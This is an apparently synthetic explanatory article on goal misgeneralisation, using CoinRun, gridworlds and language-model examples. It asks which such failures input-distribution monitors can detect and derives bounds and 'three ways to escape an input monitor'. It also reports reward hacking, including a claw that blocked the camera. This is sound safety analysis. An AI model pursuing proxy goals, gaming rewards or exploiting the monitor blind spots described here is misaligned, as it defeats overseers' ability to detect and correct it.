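# Which kinds of misgeneralisation are invisible to monitors that only watch input distributions

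## Goal misgeneralisation and monitors that watch inputs

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI model that did well in training stays competent in deployment (actual use) but pursues a proxy instead of the goal its designers want it to pursue (the intended goal). A proxy is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal on the training inputs, so designers can't tell from good training results which of the two the model has learned.

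A common safeguard for deployed models is to automatically compare current inputs with past ones and raise an alarm when they differ. Models are usually most reliable on data that resemble their training data, so unfamiliar inputs are a reasonable warning that something may go wrong, though it is less obvious that they are a warning of goal misgeneralisation in particular.

### The CoinRun experiment

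*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it collects more of a numerical reward. One demonstration, in CoinRun, has become the standard example and still appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent (a model that takes actions, here a neural network that receives the pixels of the screen) starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game.

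In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it lay in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end, usually without collecting the coin. It picked up slightly more coins than an agent that couldn't see them would have hit by accident, but its behaviour fits "move right" far better than "get the coin".

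Either "move right" or "go to the wall" could explain the agent's runs, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far, which supports "move right". Its training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different proxies, although the game had only one source of reward.

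The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralisation has two parts. The agent must get a low reward in the test, and some goal must explain its behaviour better than an unoptimised policy does (a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions). The second part compares two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. Let p_agt(τ) be its probability averaged over agents that pursue various possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over "devices", fixed policies that pursue nothing. The second part holds if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a grid world small enough for the researchers to calculate these probabilities, a policy that walked to the goal's old position was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999, while one that had memorised its moves and got stuck was classed as an agent with probability 0.07. The calculation is intractable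 for anything as large as CoinRun, and it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible rewards. In practice, people look at the behaviour and ask whether a plausible proxy explains it.

Langosco and colleagues also give two preconditions. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that survive a change of surroundings; otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions and simply breaks. And there has to be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the test. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, which are necessary but not sufficient. Whether the agent actually learns the proxy depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training method, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. "Move right" is probably easier to learn than "find the coin". (A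 small share of randomly placed coins in training made the failure much rarer.)

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned the second precondition into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. If the two objectives diverge badly somewhere outside training, and the training method could return any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong objective there. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety but doesn't give a probability of failure, because real training methods are more likely to produce some of the solutions that fit than others.

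*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that coherent wrong goals are not limited to a few hand-picked games, and that most agents do not simply behave erratically in new surroundings. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of a given colour and shape, in one or two stages of training, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. If an agent has something like stable preferences, a single score per object should be enough to predict its choices. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of the held-out pairs. These are toy mazes, but nothing in the training required such consistency.

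The same work suggests that designers will find it hard to guess the proxy in advance. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape over colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem nearly nine times in ten. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so what a model learned last is not a reliable guide to the proxy either.

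### Incompetence and bad rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two different ways in new surroundings. The agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the failure was goal misgeneralisation. The agent skilfully followed the bot around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although its input included its past rewards, and it did much worse than if it had stood still.

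Shah and colleagues therefore require that the model be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, in addition to low reward and goal-like behaviour. They provisionally take "capable" to mean that a little further tuning would make the model do the task well. If it could not have pursued the intended goal, they count the case as a capability failure. To count as pursuing a different goal, the model only has to behave in a way that is consistent with that goal and inconsistent with the intended one. It does not need an inner representation of a goal or a desire for anything.

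*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned estimate of how good each outcome is. Improving the world model should reduce failures of capability. But if the estimate of what is good is skewed, a better world model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome.

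Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly specified reward, which does not match what the designers want. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent trained with human approval to grab a ball with a claw. It put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the human judges rewarded it. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it while doing something unwanted, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the model then generalises badly from it.

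Outside toy games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralisation from a bad reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it learned to "be informative" from mostly innocent questions, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The difference matters for a monitor that only watches inputs, because a bad reward can produce bad behaviour on familiar inputs.

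### How an input monitor works

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring models in deployment to catch goal misgeneralisation, ideally before it does serious damage. The most direct way would be to check whether the model did the right thing, but somebody has to supply the right answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such answers as often late, costly or unavailable in medicine. Beyond medicine, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review by the US standards institute NIST, lists the shortage of trustworthy reference answers among the barriers to monitoring, along with the difficulty of detecting degraded performance and drift.

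Inputs, by contrast, arrive anyway. An input monitor is a test that compares deployment inputs with a reference set of inputs and uses no right answers. The version in Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, shows the parts clearly:

1. The operator sets aside a reference set, a sample of past inputs that the monitor treats as normal. Liu and colleagues keep it fixed. If new inputs join the pool, then after a change the pool slowly fills with changed inputs, and these begin to look typical.
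2. A fixed function turns each input into a single number, its score. This might be a classifier's confidence about the input, or the input's likelihood under a statistical model of past data.
3. The monitor ranks each new score among the reference scores. If nothing has changed, the ranks should average about one half, apart from errors due to the limited size of the reference set.
4. Evidence of a change builds up like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one unit and bets that the ranks will run high or low, less a small charge that covers those errors. While nothing has changed, the winnings cannot grow on average.
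5. The operator chooses a tolerable probability of false alarm, α, and the monitor raises an alarm when the winnings reach 1/α. For α = 0.05 that means twenty times the starting stake.

A classical inequality guarantees that, if the input distribution doesn't change, the monitor's winnings have at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however long it runs. This assumes that the reference set represents normal inputs to within the error the monitor allows for. After an alarm, the operator might retrain the model, gather more data or call in a human reviewer.

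Liu and colleagues' monitor belongs to the family of sequential tests, which watch a stream and try to notice a change soon after it happens. The other main families deal with batches and with single inputs:

- A two-sample test takes a batch of recent inputs and asks whether it could have come from the same distribution as the reference set. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran such tests on images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, usually after compressing each image to a few numbers.
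- An anomaly score judges one input at a time and flags it if the score passes a threshold. *Catalyst* (2026) follows the usual convention for the threshold, which lets 95% of normal inputs through.

A false-alarm rate of 5% means something different for each family of monitors. For the sequential test, it is the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime, and for the two-sample test, it is the chance of a false alarm on each batch. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines the rate for an anomaly score as the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, so a service with 100,000 normal inputs a day would get about 5,000 false flags. In all of these cases, the operator sets the threshold by looking at normal inputs, without taking the model's mistakes into account.

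Many popular scores use a trained model's uncertainty or internal features rather than measuring how unusual an input is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model can be uncertain about an ordinary input.

### Intended behaviour as a label

Let X be an input and Y the right answer to it. P(X) is the distribution of inputs. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the labelling rule, which gives the behaviour that the designers want for each input. Multiplying them gives the probability of each pair of input and right answer, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). The training and deployment distributions are P(X, Y) in training and in use, respectively.

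In classification, X might be a photograph and its label Y the name of the animal in it. Shah and colleagues extend this scheme to agents by letting X be the current state, or everything the agent has observed so far, and Y an action. In CoinRun, X is a screen and Y is a move that helps the agent reach the coin. If two moves are equally good, the labelling rule can split the probability between them. Nobody has to write these labels down, because the intended goal determines which moves are right, even though the agent receives only rewards in training.

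The scheme covers language models too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to request their values. When they then tested it on expressions with no unknowns, such as "6 + 2", the model output "What's 6?" instead of 8. It had apparently learned to put at least one question to the user before answering, which matches the intended behaviour on all ten examples.

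The model's behaviour is a function from inputs to actions, separate from both P(X) and P(Y|X). A wrong goal is a mismatch between that function and the labelling rule, and an input monitor observes neither. It has only a sample from the old P(X) and a sample from the new one. An agent's actions can influence which inputs it meets next, but the monitor detects that influence only as a further change in P(X). In CoinRun, the monitor would have to react to a coin in an odd place on the screen, without any information that the coin is what matters. It can therefore warn of a wrong goal only when a detectable change in the inputs accompanies it.

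## The types of dataset shift, applied to learned goals

Whether a wrong goal comes with a change in the input distribution depends on how deployment differs from training. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines "dataset shift" as any difference between training and deployment in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. The standard taxonomy sorts these differences by which part of P(X, Y) changes.

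### Two factorisations, four types

The joint distribution is the input distribution times the labelling rule, but it also factors the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y) is the frequency with which each answer is the right one, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the inputs that belong to a given answer. The two products are always equal, but one of them usually fits the way the data arise. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, contrast credit-card fraud, where a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud (X → Y), with medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms (Y → X). The types are:

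- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. In an example from Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 book, a public smoking ban changes people's habits but not the cancer risk that goes with a given habit.
- **Prior-probability shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. An epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes. In the pure form, P(X) stays as it was.
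- **Mixed shift:** P(X) and P(Y|X) both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this rarer than the others, and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve.

The names for these shifts vary widely. Covariate shift is also called "population drift", and prior-probability shift is also called "label shift", "target shift" or "global drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) records "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X). "Concept drift" is the least reliable name, because some authors use it for a changed labelling rule and others, including Hinder and colleagues, use it for any change in the distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of the usual meaning.

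Some of the disagreements are about what counts as a type of shift, not just what to call it. Storkey lists six types by their causes, including "domain shift", where the way inputs are measured changes, and "sample selection bias", where some cases are more likely than others to enter the training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add concept shift, which Storkey does not list, and treat selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a type.

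Their definition of concept shift also depends on the causal direction. In X → Y problems, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. In Y → X problems, P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays fixed, as when a disease remains equally common but starts to cause different symptoms. Such a shift normally changes P(X) too, so an input monitor can detect some of what the literature calls concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines concept shift more simply, as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, whatever the causal direction. This definition suits agents well, because what is on the screen normally determines the right move.

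### What reaches the monitor

Covariate shift changes P(X) by definition, so an input monitor always has something to detect. The shift need not be harmful. Storkey points out that a model that has learned the true P(Y|X) gives the same predictions however P(X) changes. The danger arises when the model has learned a proxy instead.

Prior-probability shift nearly always changes P(X) too. Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the share of cases in which 1 is right goes from p to p′. Then the input distribution changes by

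P′(X) − P(X) = (p′ − p) · [P(X|Y=1) − P(X|Y=0)]

This is zero only if the two answers have the same distribution of inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) excludes this case because nobody could learn to tell such answers apart.

With three or more answers, the exception is a little wider. Suppose the inputs for answer C are an even mixture of those for A and B. If A and B each become five percentage points rarer and C becomes ten points more common, P(X) stays exactly the same, even if the inputs for A and B look nothing alike. A prior-probability shift is therefore visible only if the inputs separate the answers whose frequencies changed, not just some of the answers.

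Under pure concept shift, the monitor receives a sample from the same distribution as before, so it raises alarms at the same rate as it would without the shift. Hinder and colleagues therefore hold that only virtual drift needs to be considered in settings without labels. Mixed shift may trigger an alarm, but only in response to the change in P(X). A tiny change in P(X) can accompany a complete reversal of the labelling rule, and a large change can accompany a small revision.

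### One set of inputs, two explanations

An alarm also leaves the type of shift open. Take a spam filter that flags every email containing a certain word. In training, half of the emails are spam, and the word occurs in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail. In deployment, the share of emails with the word falls from 50% to 32%. Two very different explanations fit this figure exactly:

| | Training | If prior-probability shift | If covariate shift |
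| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails with the word | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Spam among emails with the word | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Spam among emails without it | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Spam overall | 50% | 20% | 39% |

Spammers may have become less active. Then spam looks the same as before but makes up only 20% of the mail, and half of the flagged emails are not spam. Or people in general may be using the word less, while it remains as good a sign of spam as it was. Then only a fifth of the flagged emails are not spam. The operator would have to read some emails to find out which is true. Collecting more unlabelled emails doesn't help, because 32% contain the word either way.

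Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that joint distributions with the same P(X) cannot be told apart from inputs alone, so input data cannot show whether a shift is prior-probability shift or covariate shift. Researchers usually choose between them by thinking about what causes what.

Factorizable joint shift allows for covariate shift and prior-probability shift at once. The new density of each pair (x, y) is the old one multiplied by u(x) · v(y), for some functions u and v. Setting v = 1 gives covariate shift, and setting u = 1 gives prior-probability shift. When both functions can vary, the inputs don't determine how much of the change comes from u and how much from v. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) states more generally that, without some assumption about the shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the right answers in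 deployment, or even their frequencies, from unlabelled data.

The distinction between these two types often matters less for agents than for spam filters. González and colleagues show that the types can overlap when each input has only one correct answer. A change in the frequencies of the answers then leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so it is also a covariate shift. This is normally the case when an intended goal determines the right move for every state that the agent can fully observe. It matters more whether a shift keeps or changes the labelling rule.

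That boundary depends on what X includes. Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that a covariate shift can stop being one when X is reduced to less information, for example by dropping a feature, whereas a prior-probability shift remains one under any such reduction. This happens because the reduction can merge inputs that have different right answers. If the relative frequency of those inputs then changes, the average right answer for the merged input changes too, and the labelling rule appears to have changed.

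### A toy case with numbers

In a simplified version of CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, and the agent learns to go right. Let X be the position of the coin and Y the direction the designers want the agent to go. The agent makes one decision per level.

In Case A, the coin is elsewhere in 60% of deployment levels. The designers still want the agent to go to the coin, so "go right" is wrong in those levels. In Case B, the levels look exactly as they did in training, but in half of them the designers want the agent to stop because of a condition that isn't on the screen. "Go right" is wrong in that half.

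| | Training | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels with the coin on the right | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Right answer when the coin is on the right | Go right | Go right | Go right in half, stop in half |
| Levels in which "go right" is wrong | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Type of shift | None | Covariate | Pure concept |

The failures are about equally bad, but a monitor that reads the position of the coin would catch Case A almost at once. The chance that ten deployment levels in a row all have the coin on the right is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. In Case B, it could watch a million levels and have no more reason for an alarm than at the start. (It is no accident that the inputs change so much in Case A, since a fixed labelling rule forces the inputs to move when a model that was right in training starts to make errors.)

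Both cases also change P(Y) a lot. "Go right" was the correct answer in every training level, but it is correct in only 40% of levels in Case A and 50% in Case B. If the hidden condition had held in, say, 1% of training levels, Case B would fit the definition of a prior-probability shift exactly. Unlike most such shifts, it would not change the input distribution, because the levels in which the agent should stop look the same as the others.

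Now suppose the condition had been on the screen all along, as a lamp that was always off in training and is on in half of the deployment levels. Write Z for the state of the lamp. The rule P(Y|X, Z) is the same in training and deployment: stop if the lamp is on, otherwise go to the coin. Only the frequency of Z has changed, so Case B has become a covariate shift, and it is as easy to detect as Case A. Without the lamp, the monitor is left with

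P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) · P(z|X)

where the sum runs over the states z of the hidden condition. The change in how often the condition holds is now part of the labelling rule. This is the loss of information that Tasche describes, and it means that pure concept shift doesn't require designers to change their minds. It is enough that something relevant has changed which nobody feeds to the monitor.

It is debatable whether Case B is goal misgeneralisation. If the agent has no more information than the monitor, no amount of tuning would enable it to stop in the right levels, so the failure is one of capability by Shah and colleagues' criterion. The case is more clearly goal misgeneralisation if the agent could find out about the condition, say by opening a message that the operator doesn't pass on to the monitor. A slightly tuned agent would then do the task well, and an agent that ignores the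 message and runs right is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition excludes any case in which the agent's own observations stay the same, because it assumes that some aspect of the environment, and with it the distribution of observations, changes at test time.

### The published examples

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise the pattern common to the published examples as a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift". They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a constant C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. In Case A, α is 0 and β is 0.6.

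Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy within some margin ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the achievable reward there. The reward function stays the same and only the mix of levels changes, so this is a covariate shift, at least for an agent that observes the whole level.

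The experiments mostly fit this description. In the table, CoinRun, the mazes, and Keys and Chests are from Langosco and colleagues, and the rest are from Shah and colleagues.

| Example | Training | Deployment | Type of shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Covariate |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Covariate |
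| Maze with line and gem | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Covariate, if the designers want lines |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Covariate |
| Monster Gridworld | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps, with monsters often gone | Covariate |
| Tree Gridworld | Plenty of trees | Few trees | Covariate |
| Arithmetic expressions | Two unknowns | No unknowns | Covariate |
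| Following a partner | Partner takes the correct order | Partner takes a wrong order | Covariate, if X includes past rewards |
| InstructGPT | Mostly innocent questions | Harmful question | Covariate, unless the reward was at fault |

In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in training, so an agent that grabs every key does well. When keys are plentiful, it detours to collect all of them before it opens the last chest, although it needs only half. Sometimes it spends the rest of the episode chasing the pictures of its inventory keys in a corner of the screen. A monitor that counts keys and chests would detect the new ratio immediately.

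In the two gridworlds, unlike the other examples, the agent itself causes the shift. In Monster Gridworld, the agent earns rewards for apples and can pick up shields, which destroy the monsters that run into them. After about 25 steps, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters. It keeps collecting shields it no longer needs and gets fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Nothing in the outside world has changed, and the first 25 steps of each episode look normal, so the monitor can react only once the agent is in the new situation. In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continually and has no separate test phase. It gets better at chopping down trees until hardly any are left, although the best policy is to spare trees when they are scarce so that new ones grow quickly. Shah and colleagues treat all of the agent's past experience as the training data.

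Six of the nine examples are plain covariate shifts, and the other three are covariate shifts under a condition. Most known cases of goal misgeneralisation are therefore visible in principle to a monitor that watches inputs, though a particular monitor may still miss them. But this is weak evidence about goal misgeneralisation in general, because the obvious way to demonstrate it is to keep the reward and change the levels, which produces a covariate shift. Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires the observations to change. Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples don't tell us much about how often it happens in practice.

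In the maze with the line and the gem, training never included a red line or a yellow gem, so the training data don't determine which of them the agent should prefer. Langosco and colleagues call its preference for the gem goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the designers want lines. CoinRun has the same gap, since no training level had the coin in the middle, but nobody doubts what the designers want there. In such cases, the condition "the labelling rule has not changed" means that the intended goal already had an answer for the new inputs. Tasche's 2026 analysis avoids the problem by assuming that whatever can happen in deployment also had some chance of happening in training. Tasche admits that this assumption is rather strong, and CoinRun violates it.

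The agent that follows its partner is a real instance of the toy case with the lamp. The correct order of the spheres is random in each episode, so at the start a partner that takes a wrong order looks much like an expert, and only the penalties reveal that the order is wrong. If X includes the penalties, the labelling rule is the same as in training (when an order earns penalties, try another one) and only the inputs have changed. For a monitor that reads the positions of the agent, the partner and the spheres but not the rewards, much of this covariate shift becomes concept shift, because following the partner was right in training and is wrong now in situations that look the same.

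*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives a language-model example of a covariate shift that would be very hard to spot. The right answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position instead of their content. Spreading the right answers over all the options changes the input distribution, because there are now questions whose right answer is B. But each of these questions still looks ordinary, so a monitor would have to be able to answer them to notice the difference.

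The closest thing to Case B in this literature is hypothetical. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that picked up the goal of booking restaurants instead of arranging meetings where the user prefers them. During the pandemic, the user asks to set up a meeting with a friend in exactly the same words as before. Booking a table used to be the right response, but now the assistant should ask whether they want to meet in person or online. On the opening message alone, this is a pure concept shift. The conversation becomes unusual only when the user turns down the restaurant, after the assistant has made the wrong suggestion. Shah and colleagues add that training always has many such fixed features, such as there being no major world war or clean water being cheap in developed countries. A user who wants to meet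 a friend for dinner is unlikely to mention any of them.

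## When a wrong goal must show up in the inputs

Most of the published examples are covariate shifts, in which the labelling rule stays the same and the trained model usually does too. When both are fixed, we can work out how much the inputs must change before the model can fail.

### The lower bound

Assume for simplicity that each input has one right answer. The disagreement set, D, contains the inputs on which the model's behaviour differs from that answer. For the CoinRun agent, these are the screens on which running right leads away from the coin. As long as neither the model nor the rule changes, D stays the same, and only the frequency of the inputs in it can change. The bound follows in three steps:

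1. The model makes an error exactly when the input falls in D. If P is the input distribution in training and P′ the one in deployment, the error rates are P(D) and P′(D).
2. Suppose that the error rate is at most e in training and at least d in deployment. Then the probability of D has risen by at least d − e.
3. The total variation distance between two distributions, written TV(P, P′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. "The input falls in D" is one such event, so the largest difference is at least as big as the difference for D.

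Therefore

TV(P, P′) ≥ P′(D) − P(D) ≥ d − e

In Case A of the toy example, the agent is wrong in 60% of deployment levels and in no training levels, so the distance must be at least 0.6. It is exactly 0.6, because the coin has moved to positions that never occurred in training in 60% of the deployment levels.

The bound also holds if several moves are right or the model acts partly at random. The model then has some probability of acting wrongly on each input. Because that probability lies between 0 and 1, its average can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

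The same argument applies to the distinguishing levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper. These levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, so the two distributions of levels are at least β − α apart, whatever the agent does. The paper mainly covers cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1.

The converse is false. If every deployment level had a new background colour, the distance would be 1 even for an agent that collected every coin. The operator also can't tell from the bound which event to watch, because they don't know D. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model trained on correct labels might learn to predict either the correct labels or the labels that a human engineer would give. These labels match throughout training but differ on adversarial code. Such code has to become more common before the model's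 error rate can rise, but a monitor that can't distinguish it from ordinary code won't detect the increase.

### When the labelling rule can change too

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a more general bound for models that learn in one setting and work in another:

deployment error ≤ training error + distance between the input distributions + difference between the labelling rules

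To see why, we can go from the training error to the deployment error in two steps. The first step replaces the old labelling rule with the new one but keeps the training inputs. The error can rise only where the two rules differ, so it rises by at most their average difference on those inputs. The second step replaces the training inputs with the deployment inputs. The rule is now fixed, so the lower bound applies, and the error rises by at most TV(P, P′). Reversing the steps gives the same result, except that the difference between the rules is averaged over deployment inputs. Both versions are valid, so we can use the smaller.

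Ben-David and colleagues' theorem counts the total variation distance twice. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, of a course on transfer learning, derive the sharper version used here, which counts it once. In the toy example, it gives:

| | Training error | Distance between inputs | Difference between rules | Deployment error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Case B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
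| Mixed case | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the mixed case, the coin is elsewhere in 20% of levels, and the hidden condition that should make the agent stop holds in a quarter of the rest, which is another 20% of all levels. Even a monitor that measured the change in the inputs perfectly would therefore account for only half of the errors. The bound is exact in all three cases here, but it is often loose in others. If the designers decided they did want the agent to run to the right, the labelling rule would change and the errors would disappear.

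For a learned goal, the training error is how often the model departs from what the designers want on training inputs. It can be large even in a model with perfect training scores if the reward was a bad measure of what they want. The distance between the input distributions limits how much a change in the situations the model meets can increase the rate of conflict between the proxy and the intended goal. The difference between the rules is how much the intended goal now requires different behaviour on the same inputs.

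Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference between the rules to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their main examples, which come from language processing, since a noun in a newspaper is generally still a noun in a medical abstract. The assumption is less safe for a meeting-scheduling assistant that receives no information about a pandemic.

Without labels from deployment, an operator can't check this assumption. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) found in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that most of the bounds they compared contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data. Even the total variation distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions.

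Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace it with a narrower distance, measured only on the sets of inputs where two models from a chosen class would disagree. This suits learned goals quite well, because D is one of these sets if the class contains both the model that pursues the proxy and one that pursues the intended goal. The operator can approximate a distance of this kind without labels by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs. But the new bound also replaces the difference between the rules with the combined training and deployment error of the best single model in the class, and measuring that error still needs labels from deployment.

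### Three ways to escape an input monitor

Rearranging the general bound gives

TV(P, P′) ≥ deployment error − training error − difference between the labelling rules

If a model fails often in deployment and the input monitor raises no alarm, at least one of the following must be true:

- **The fault was already there in training.** The deployment error is no higher than the training error, or not much higher, so the inputs don't have to change.
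- **The labelling rule changed,** as in Case B.
- **The inputs changed, but the monitor didn't register it.** Total variation distance covers every possible event, whereas a real monitor reduces each input to a score and has a limited number of inputs to work with.

The next section covers old faults and changed rules, and the one after it covers changes that a monitor misses. A failure can also combine all three, with each contributing too little to attract attention.

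*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which choosing the program with the smaller change in inputs would have meant choosing the worse one. The researchers trained programs to label words by part of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and tested them on biomedical abstracts. They measured the difference between the two kinds of text on a scale from 0 to 2. With the full set of word features, the difference was 1.80 and the program mislabelled 25% of the words in the abstracts. When random projections compressed the features to 200 numbers, the difference fell to 0.22, but the error rose to 56%. The compression had discarded much of the information the program needed, so the program already fitted its training data badly.

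All of this assumes that the model doesn't change. If the operator updates it, D changes too, and errors can rise on the same inputs, though the operator knows about the update. For an agent that keeps learning, like the one in Tree Gridworld, the bound applies only to the agent at a given moment.

### When the agent causes the shift

As in the two gridworlds, an agent can cause the shift itself. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car trained on data in which a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. The car learns to repeat its previous action. Sooner or later it brakes by mistake, and because its next input includes the fact that it has just braked, it brakes again. The first mistake can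 happen on an ordinary stretch of road, with the unusual inputs appearing only afterwards.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that such mistakes can compound. Suppose a model errs with probability ε at each step in the situations that the expert encountered. If its mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would make Tε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. But a single mistake can lead to situations the expert never encountered, where the model may err at every remaining step. The worst case therefore grows with T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes per task instead of 0.1.

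Spencer and colleagues also show that the damage is more limited if the expert visited every situation that the model will reach. If no situation is more than C times as common for the model as it was for the expert, the model's error rate is at most C times ε. So a model's error rate can rise from e to d only if some situations become at least d/e times as common. This condition is informative when errors are rare. A rise from 0.01% to 1% requires a total variation distance of only 0.0099, but some of the inputs on which the model errs must become at least 100 times as common.

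Language-model agents cause shifts of this kind too. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two weaker models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating it. They ran each model 50 times on the same ten problems. At every turn, they converted the run's history so far into a list of numbers and measured how far the imitators' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Separate sets of the expert's runs stayed close to each other.

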